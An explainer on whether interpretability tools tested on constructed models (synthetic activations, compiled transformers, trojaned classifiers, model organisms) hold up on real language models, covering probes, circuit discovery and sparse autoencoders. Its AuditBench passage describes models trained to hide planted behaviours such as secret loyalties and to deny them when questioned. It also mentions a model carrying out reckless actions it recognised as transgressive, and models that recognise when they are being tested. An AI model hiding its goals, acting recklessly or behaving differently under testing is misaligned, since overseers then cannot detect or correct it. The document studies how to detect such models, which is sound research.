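# Whether interpretability methods validated on constructed models proved useful on real frontier models

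## What constructed models are and what counts as success on a real one

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of network behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. Engineers choose the network's structure and training text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the resulting program, so there is no source code to read. Researchers try to work out parts of how it operates, such as which concepts the network represents, which components carry out a given step, and whether training has left the model with a goal its developer did not intend.

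Developers would like to use such knowledge to catch misuse or to examine a model for hidden goals before release, but first they need some reason to trust the tools. Researchers often try a tool on a constructed model, meaning a model or synthetic dataset built so that they know the correct answer to an interpretability question, called the ground truth, in advance. A tool that finds the ground truth there may not help with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Scott Alexander wrote in a 2026 explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten that in 2024 and 2025, strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones. That is too sweeping for some tools, since Google now runs one of the simplest on Gemini.

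### Why nobody can mark an explanation of a trained model

A saliency map is a heat map over a photograph that purports to show which parts of it mattered to an image classifier. On a picture of a bird it may light up the outline, the eye and the beak, and a viewer naturally concludes that the classifier relied on those. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing at all, and got maps that looked just as convincing. The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks (2025), in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, uses the case as a warning. The maps seem to have worked as something like an edge detector, and their plausibility said little about the network. (Marks adds that saliency maps may still have given real insights in some settings.)

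With language models the difficulty is greater, because researchers do not agree on what a correct answer would look like. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a "feature", the unit of meaning that many tools are supposed to find, and tentatively defined it as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they had no list of a language model's true features to compare their results with, and that they were unsure whether "true concepts" exist inside the model.

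Circuits raise the same problem. A circuit is a set of components that together perform some task, and the usual evidence for one is that interfering with those components changes the output as predicted. But researchers run this check in several competing ways, which give different results. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding out which version is sound would require seeing whether it tells true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits in the models of interest.

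Neuroscience faced this problem earlier. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor with 3,510 transistors that engineers fully understand. They disabled the transistors one at a time in a simulation and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing 1,565 of them had no effect and removing 1,560 stopped every game, but some removals stopped only one game. Someone interpreting this as a brain-lesion study might conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor". It doesn't, because the transistors implement small general-purpose functions such as adders. Jonas and Kording could identify the error only because they could check the interpretation against the chip's design.

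### Four kinds of constructed model

The simplest kind contains no network. When a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer; these internal numbers are the activations. Researchers can manufacture activations directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate lists of 768 numbers from 16,384 features, each of which is a fixed direction in the 768-dimensional space. For every sample a program decides which features are active (34 on average), gives each a strength, and adds them up:

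a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here each d is a feature's direction, each c is its strength, and b is a constant offset. In any one sample, most features have zero strength. The program also imitates some of the structure of real concepts. For example, a feature for "golden retriever" can be active only when the feature for "dog" is. The benchmark tests sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the true directions, they can compare each learned direction with the ones they chose.

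A second approach is to train a small network on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five made-up input features in two internal dimensions. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored all five as overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. These networks were small enough to understand completely, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real ones. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used eight-layer networks trained on the move lists of chess and Othello games, a task closer to language. The chess network receives only the moves, not the board position, yet 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. Researchers can use the rules to compute whether there is a knight on f3 after any sequence of moves,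 then look for a matching signal in the activations.

This kind of ground truth may not describe what the model learned. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the facts that generated the data from the facts that the model uses. A trained network may rely on a shortcut that its designers never thought of, so a tool that fails to find the intended feature may be right. For this reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with networks whose weights people set by hand. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) proposes the more laborious approach of training a small network, reverse-engineering it fully and then testing tools against it.

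Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that translates a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Because the program is known, there is no doubt about what the compiled transformer does. Their running example computes, at each position of a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On the input "x a c x", one layer marks each token as x or not, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The next layer averages those marks over all positions up to the current one, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the 14 dimensions in the network's activations, twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so researchers can check whether an interpretability tool correctly identifies where each step happens.

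The last kind is a full-size language model with a planted behaviour, which researchers call a model organism after the fruit flies and mice of biology. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some variants learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained them not to disclose it when asked. The auditor is an AI agent with various tools. It questions a variant, then submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them names the planted behaviour.

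Of the four, model organisms most resemble the systems people worry about, but researchers know the least about their internals. Sheshadri and colleagues know what each variant was trained to do, but not which weights produce the behaviour or what else the training changed. A model organism can therefore test whether a tool finds a behaviour, but it is a poor test of whether the tool explains the mechanism.

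### Reading, changing and scoring activations

The linear probe is the simplest tool for reading activations and the one most often used for comparison. It is a linear classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, for instance prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. For an activation x it computes

p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

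Astral Codex Ten describes a model with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) on text about cats. A probe could use these averages as its weights w, with a bias b of −0.5. A new text with activations (1.0, 0.2, 0.4) then gives 0.80 + 0 + 0.14 − 0.5 = 0.44, which σ converts to a score of about 0.61. Another text with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) gives −0.35 and a score of about 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels the first text as being about cats and the second as not. Real probes work the same way with thousands of dimensions, but they also have to combine many tokens into one classification. The simplest way is to average w · x over the whole prompt.

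Steering vectors change activations instead of reading them. To make one, Sheshadri and colleagues ran a model on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest responses, and took the difference between the activations at the last token in layer 40. They then added that difference to the activations at every token in the same layer while the model wrote its answer, to try to make it more honest. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are all white-box tools, which use the model's internals. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs, and the most obvious is asking the model questions.

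Detectors such as probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

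A detector with a high AUROC on familiar data can still be of little use, because a monitor on a public chatbot will meet attacks that were not in its training set. Researchers therefore also run out-of-distribution tests, on data that differ systematically from the training data. Smith and colleagues trained detectors of harmful intent on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters. Their training prompts included four jailbreaks, which are pieces of text added around a request to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. Their out-of-distribution set used two others. Both sets also included prompts that merely look harmful. In the training set, these asked, for example, how many words a nasty request contains, and in the test set they asked for the request to be repeated in capitals. A detector that had only learned to recognise nasty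 words, or one particular jailbreak, should do badly on this test.

### From a constructed model to a model in use

A method can succeed at three levels. At the first, it recovers the ground truth of a constructed model. At the second, it works on an ordinary trained model, in which nobody has planted anything. This is usually an open model far smaller than frontier models, such as Gemma 2 9B. At the third, it is put to practical use on a frontier model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks informed the probes Google has deployed in the user-facing version of Gemini. Another use is auditing models before release. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 drew on interpretability analyses, which indicated that the model recognised certain reckless actions as transgressive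 while it carried them out. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use.

Reaching the top step does not prove that a method is useful, because a company may use a tool to learn only what it could have learned with less effort. A method is useful if it helps with a downstream task more than the best low-effort baseline does. A downstream task is a practical task that one can state without mentioning interpretability. Marks gives "make the model more honest" as an example; "find a circuit for this behaviour" does not qualify, since only an interpretability method could achieve it. A baseline is a simpler or easier method that the new one has to beat. For honesty, the baselines include telling the model to be honest and training it on honest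 examples. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue along similar lines in a position paper, which proposes judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside its own field.

The word "best" matters because researchers can overlook a competitive baseline, as Marks did when testing one of his own methods. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies without using gender, given training data in which gender and profession always went together. Their method found the internal units that seemed related to gender and switched them off. It did well against the only reasonable baseline they could think of, but Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier was also competitive.

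A probe that detects harmful requests is useful even if it only matches the accuracy of the main alternative, a second language model that reads every prompt, because the probe costs less. Kramár and colleagues note that the second model could double the cost of the service, whereas the probe reads activations that the chatbot already produces when it runs.

This standard is demanding, and a single result under it can mislead. Smith and colleagues, who used nearly the same standard, compare their position to having a hammer and looking for a nail. They say that one failure may only mean they picked an unsuitable task, and that one success may be cherry-picked.

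### How a passed test can mislead

A constructed model may be easier to interpret than a real one. Compiled transformers are the clearest case. Gupta and colleagues observe that most of the weights and activations in these models are zero and that each variable has its own space, whereas ordinary training spreads variables out and makes them overlap. A tool tuned on compiled transformers may depend on these properties. Model organisms look more natural, but in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the way they trained a behaviour into models of about one billion parameters affected how easy it was to detect, even when the models showed it equally often. A constructed model might also be harder to audit than an ordinary one if it has been trained to conceal its behaviour.

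An easy test is still useful for ruling methods out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic activations as a lower bound in this sense. They built the data to satisfy the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that concepts are directions, so a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model, but passing does not show that it will.

The other danger is that the test measures something its users do not need, and a more realistic constructed model will not fix that. A sparse autoencoder can score well at reproducing activations while its dictionary entries miss the true features. In AuditBench, some tools produced good evidence of the hidden behaviour when Sheshadri and colleagues judged the output by itself, but the auditing agent did no better with them. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate the signal from the noise,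 and sometimes it had the evidence but did not guess the behaviour correctly.

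## Planted defects and known circuits, 2020 to 2025

### Bugs and shortcuts in image classifiers

Some of the first planted defects were in image classifiers, where researchers tested whether saliency maps could help an engineer with a faulty network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers with deliberate bugs. For one bug, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. All 15 saliency methods revealed this, producing maps close to those expected from a network that relies on the background, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 (identical images score 1).

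Other bugs were harder to see. When the researchers flipped the labels on 10% of the training images, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers looked at each classifier's predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it for sale. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal classifier. Some testers still recommended it. The testers firmly rejected classifiers with other bugs, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could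 have seen without a map.

In practice, engineers usually don't know what defect to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's text tag to every image from a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Saliency maps for the faulty networks highlighted the tag when it was present, but the maps also tended to highlight it for networks that ignored it. On untagged X-rays, which might be all that an engineer unaware of the tag would have, no method reliably showed that anything was wrong. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone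 who knew about it.

The same researchers tested 200 people on a dog-breed classifier with a planted shortcut. People who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who also saw explanations, but were not warned about shortcuts, gave it 3. Among those who were warned, only the users of one method, TCAV, rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, so it is better suited to confirming a suspected shortcut than to finding an unsuspected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure detection of unknown shortcuts and argued, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may be effective at it.

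### Trojans and the edge detector

A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 categories, by tampering with a small fraction of its training images. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network classify the picture as a bullfrog 96% of the time. Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, or ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network classify the picture as a cicada only 31% of the time.

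The researchers gave saliency methods an easy version of the task, in which every picture already contained the trigger. They ran 16 methods on 100 pictures with a planted patch and measured how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Their baseline was an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat the baseline. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average.

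Feature synthesis is more ambitious because it doesn't need a picture of the trigger. The tool generates images that push the network towards the suspicious output, and a person tries to work out the trigger from those images. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones, each on 100 people who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. None of the methods worked on the style triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported a new record in a later contest on the same benchmark, but helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still challenging.

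One of the new methods from 2023 was also somewhat useful on a network with no trojans. It searches a large collection of photographs for ones that fool a classifier when pasted into another picture. Casper and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ResNet-18 to look for examples of all nine previously published attacks of this kind, and it found them without human help. It also found new flaws. For example, adding a cat could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton. The method did much worse when the two categories were unrelated. Out of 1,000 photographs meant to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one worked on at least half the pictures.

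Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so natural bugs may be harder to find. They are also unsure how much failing their benchmark should count against a tool, because the benchmark covers only twelve trojans and one kind of task. Results on language models were no better at first. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best entries in a 2023 competition to recover planted triggers did about as well as randomly sampling similar sentences.

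### Compiling a program into a transformer

Someone can find a trigger without learning how the network processes it. Researchers who study circuits want to identify those processing steps, and to test their methods they need models whose steps they already know. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to provide such models.

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Every layer reads from a list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream, and adds its results to that list. Tracr takes programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match these two kinds of layer.

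Tracr first represents the earlier program, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, as a graph in which the tokens lead to the marks and the marks lead to the fractions. It then lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the text length are both limited. Next, it translates each operation separately. Marking a token requires only that token, so the marking operation becomes an MLP, while averaging requires several positions and becomes an attention head, one of the units in an attention layer.

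The compiler then assigns these pieces to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Its transformers always begin with attention and end with an MLP, so the marking goes into the first MLP and the averaging into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. Finally, Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and writes out the weights without any training.

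Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more natural by using training to compress them into fewer dimensions. With one program, which sorts numbers, the compressed model still got almost every answer right, but its intermediate activations no longer matched those of the original. It seems to have encoded each number's target position differently. The program was then no longer an exact ground truth for the model. Lindner and colleagues recommended treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

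### Activation patching and ACDC on the compiled model

Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding circuits. A researcher runs the model on a normal input and on a "corrupted" one, and saves the activations from the corrupted run. They then rerun the normal input with one component's activation replaced by its saved value. If the output changes, that component matters for the task.

On "x a c x", the compiled model produces the marks 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. On the corrupted input "a x c a", the marks are 0, 1, 0, 0. Replacing the original marks with these changes the output to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first MLP, which computes the marks, affects the output. Replacing the first attention layer's output in the same way changes nothing, because that layer contributes nothing on either input.

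A large model has too many connections for anyone to test by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them, and prunes the graph as follows:

1. Keep all the edges at first, and choose a threshold τ.
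2. Start at the output and work backwards through the nodes.
3. For each edge into the current node, temporarily replace what flows along it with the value from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how far the output is from the full model's output. If removing the edge increases this distance by less than τ, remove it for good. Otherwise, put it back.

In symbols, ACDC deletes an edge e from the remaining graph H when

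D(H without e) − D(H) < τ

where D is the distance between the graph's output and the full model's output. For language models, Conmy and colleagues mostly used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For compiled models they used the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers.

In the example, ACDC begins with the edges into the output. Replacing the input from the second attention layer changes the first fraction by 1 and the last by 1/4, a distance of √(1 + 1/16), or about 1.03. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1, so ACDC keeps the edge. It deletes the edge from the last MLP because the change there is zero. It then moves back to the second attention layer, where it keeps the edge from the first MLP (1.03 again) and deletes the one from the first attention layer. The remaining path, from the tokens through the marks to the fractions, is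 the program. Conmy and colleagues used a finer graph, in which this circuit has ten edges.

ACDC's results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted input. If that input were "x b b x", the marks would be the same as before, so patching them would have no effect and ACDC would delete an edge that belongs to the circuit. Conmy and colleagues had a similar problem with components that depend only on a token's position, because positions are the same in both runs. They had to randomise the position signal in the corrupted run to recover those components. Overwriting activations with zeros is the alternative, and it needs no second input.

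### From compiled circuits to GPT-2 small

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had found by hand in ordinary trained models. The best known uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters. It performs a task called indirect object identification. For example, when a sentence about John and Mary's trip to a shop breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "John". Another GPT-2 circuit completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and a third, in a small four-layer model, fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code.

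The scores below are areas under the curve and can be read like a detector's AUROC. A score of 1.0 means that ACDC perfectly separated the edges in the circuit from the rest.

| Circuit | Kind of model | Patching with corrupted activations | Patching with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's | Compiled | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list | Compiled | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.54 |
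| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Python variable names | Small trained model | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Setting activations to zero worked best on compiled models but was the worse option on all three trained models. Someone who had tuned ACDC on Tracr alone would have chosen zeros, seen perfect scores, and then got 0.54 on the best-known circuit in GPT-2. A likely reason is that most activations in a compiled model are already zero, so a zero just means that a variable is absent. In a trained model, setting an activation to zero can push later layers into states they would never normally reach.

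Using corrupted activations, ACDC recovered much of the indirect-object circuit. In one eight-minute run, it selected nine attention heads, which were all in the circuit researchers had found by hand and were together sufficient for the task. It missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With a much lower threshold, it found some of these, along with many heads outside the hand-identified circuit.

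It is hard to say whether those extra heads were mistakes. Conmy and colleagues point out that circuits found by hand probably include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones, so these scores partly measure agreement with earlier researchers. They also ran the methods on networks with scrambled weights, much like the 2018 check on saliency maps. Two rival methods sometimes found "circuits" that reproduced the scrambled network's behaviour, which suggests these methods were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

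### Training a known circuit into a more natural model

InterpBench was an attempt to build transformers with reliably known circuits but without the artificial weights. Gupta and colleagues start with a program and an untrained transformer, and decide in advance which component will carry out each step. During training, they run the program on one input but replace the value of one variable with the value it has on a second input. They make the matching replacement in the transformer and penalise it if its output differs from the program's. In the running example, swapping in the marks 0, 1, 0, 0 makes the program output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the transformer must output the same.

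This technique, interchange intervention training, already existed, but it does not stop components without an assigned step from influencing the output. When they do, the real circuit is larger than the intended one. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping an unassigned component's activation. They trained 86 transformers this way, 85 from compiled programs and one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

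The weights of these transformers resemble those of ordinarily trained networks much more than compiled weights do, and ACDC's behavior on them was also closer to its behavior on ordinarily trained networks. However, when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the intended circuit did affect the output. They say this might mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, or only that setting activations to zero is an unreliable test.

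They then compared ACDC with faster methods on 16 of the models. ACDC has to test edges one at a time, whereas edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients, which give the change in the output for a tiny change in each activation:

effect ≈ (corrupted activation − normal activation) · gradient

This assumes that the output changes linearly between the two activations, which is often wrong. A variant that uses integrated gradients reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points in between. Subnetwork probing instead trains a mask, a set of switches that turns off as much of the model as possible while preserving its output.

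ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing was a close third when it masked edges, but clearly worse than ACDC when it masked whole components. Plain attribution patching did poorly. This ranking was much clearer than the one Conmy and colleagues had obtained from a handful of circuits, where ACDC and subnetwork probing were hard to tell apart.

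The training method may have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, perhaps because the models were trained until they passed every swap test. Small gradients would handicap plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these small models will not give faithful results on the largest ones. But a method that fails here because of tiny gradients might do better on a model with larger gradients.

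### The same methods on trained language models

Two years after ACDC, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) let researchers compare circuit methods on the same models and tasks. It used four ordinary open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a fifth that the team trained, much as in InterpBench, to have a known indirect-object circuit. The tasks covered indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. GPT-2 small, the subject of much earlier circuit work, gets 92% on indirect objects but only 6% on the simple multiple-choice questions, so a circuit for that task has to come from a more capable model. The largest model in the benchmark has eight billion parameters and was well short of the frontier in 2025.

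Without a true circuit to compare against, Mueller and colleagues measured how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves when corrupted activations replace everything outside it. They call this faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that fits the corrupted input. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 with every component patched, faithfulness is 0.75.

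A large circuit can score well by including most of the model, so they computed f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarised the curve in two ways. The area under the curve is higher for methods that find components which help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how closely the circuits match the full model, including components that hurt performance, such as the heads that ACDC tended to miss in GPT-2. For the model with a known circuit, they could instead report the AUROC over its edges.

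Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and mask optimisation performed best. Attribution patching with integrated gradients also did well on InterpBench, where it tied for first place. But subnetwork probing, which optimises a mask, did worse there than ACDC, and much worse in the version that masks whole components. The small gradients in the InterpBench models could explain why the results differ, although the two benchmarks also measure different things. A method that preserves a model's behaviour using different edges from the ones the model normally uses would do well on faithfulness and badly on edge recovery.

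A second part of MIB tested methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept. A method trained with labels did best, and sparse autoencoders did no better than using the model's individual neurons.

Later in 2025, researchers competed to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable. The benchmark gave researchers a way to improve their methods on ordinary models, but it did not measure whether anyone could use the circuits for a downstream task.

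### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Circuit research reached a frontier model in 2025 by a different method. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They trained the transcoder to approximate the MLPs' computation using features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they traced how the active features influence each other and the output, and called the result an attribution graph. They applied the method first to an 18-layer language model and then to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024.

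Nobody knows the true circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the researchers had to check the graphs by experiment. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper, treats a graph as a source of hypotheses, which the researchers tested and refined by perturbing the model and observing what happened. In the 18-layer model, for instance, they inhibited some of the features in the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the output changed.

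Perturbing a feature to test the graph follows much the same logic as activation patching. It can show that the feature has the effect the graph predicts, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone. It is weaker evidence that the graph is complete, because an experiment on one feature reveals little about mechanisms the graph leaves out. The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original by different steps, so it is important to perturb the original model as well.

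Tests on compiled models do not seem to have influenced the adoption of attribution graphs. Both papers introduce the method through its results on trained language models. The known-circuit benchmarks of the time would not have helped much, since each InterpBench model carries out a single small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their comparison because these models had too few features for a meaningful test, and a cross-layer transcoder would have had the same problem.

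## Sparse autoencoders, from toy data to large language models, 2022 to 2024

Sparse autoencoders grew out of research on constructed models. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents this history as a case study in how research on a toy model can lead to a tool for real ones.

### Three features in two dimensions

Individual neurons in language models are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this, since a network that stores features as overlapping directions can spread each feature across many neurons. Other researchers had suggested the idea before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in their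 tiny networks.

The simplest way to see how it works is to store three features in two dimensions. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so if only the first feature is active, the readout is (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two unwanted values are called interference. The network then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and gets (1, 0, 0), the original feature values.

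If the first two features are active together, the readout is (0.5, 0.5, −1), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output shows the right features but at half their true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and the readout is zero for all three.

Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is independently active 5% of the time, always with strength 1. The triangle then has an average squared error of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for a network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle does slightly worse (0.56 against 0.50). The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed the same pattern. Those without a ReLU never used superposition, because they could not remove the interference.

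Features in language are probably rare, since most tokens have nothing to do with any given person or subject. Large networks also have room for many more features than the triangle suggests. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the neat geometric arrangements they had found.

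### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition partly for safety reasons. With a complete list of a model's features, someone might be able to argue that the model would never deliberately deceive people. The researchers suggested training models without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two approaches.

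Anthropic tried to train models without superposition and gave up. Bricken and colleagues explain why using an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally likely features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to more than one feature, even when there is no superposition.

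That left finding the directions afterwards, for which researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder. For an activation x it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first line, the encoder, gives a strength to each of the m dictionary entries, called latents, and the ReLU sets many of these strengths to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_d) by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. The encoder subtracts a constant offset, b_d, and the decoder adds it back. The constant bₑ affects how strong a signal has to be before a latent switches on.

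The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the total strength of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Training keeps every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

The penalty is needed because an autoencoder with more directions than dimensions can represent the same activation in many ways. The three directions of the triangle add up to zero, so d₁ also equals 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which has only one active latent.

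The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a latent's correct strength is 2 and the penalty's weight λ is 1, the autoencoder minimises (2 − f)² + f, where f is the strength it assigns, which gives f = 1.5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by separating the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of their strengths, and applying the penalty only to the decision.

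### The toy data of 2022

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), then at the AI company Conjecture, tested whether sparse autoencoders would find the right directions. They described the work in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

They generated the activations with a program, without training a network. The program drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the true features. For each sample it activated an average of about five features, with some much more common than others. It gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1 and added them up, and the autoencoder received only the sums.

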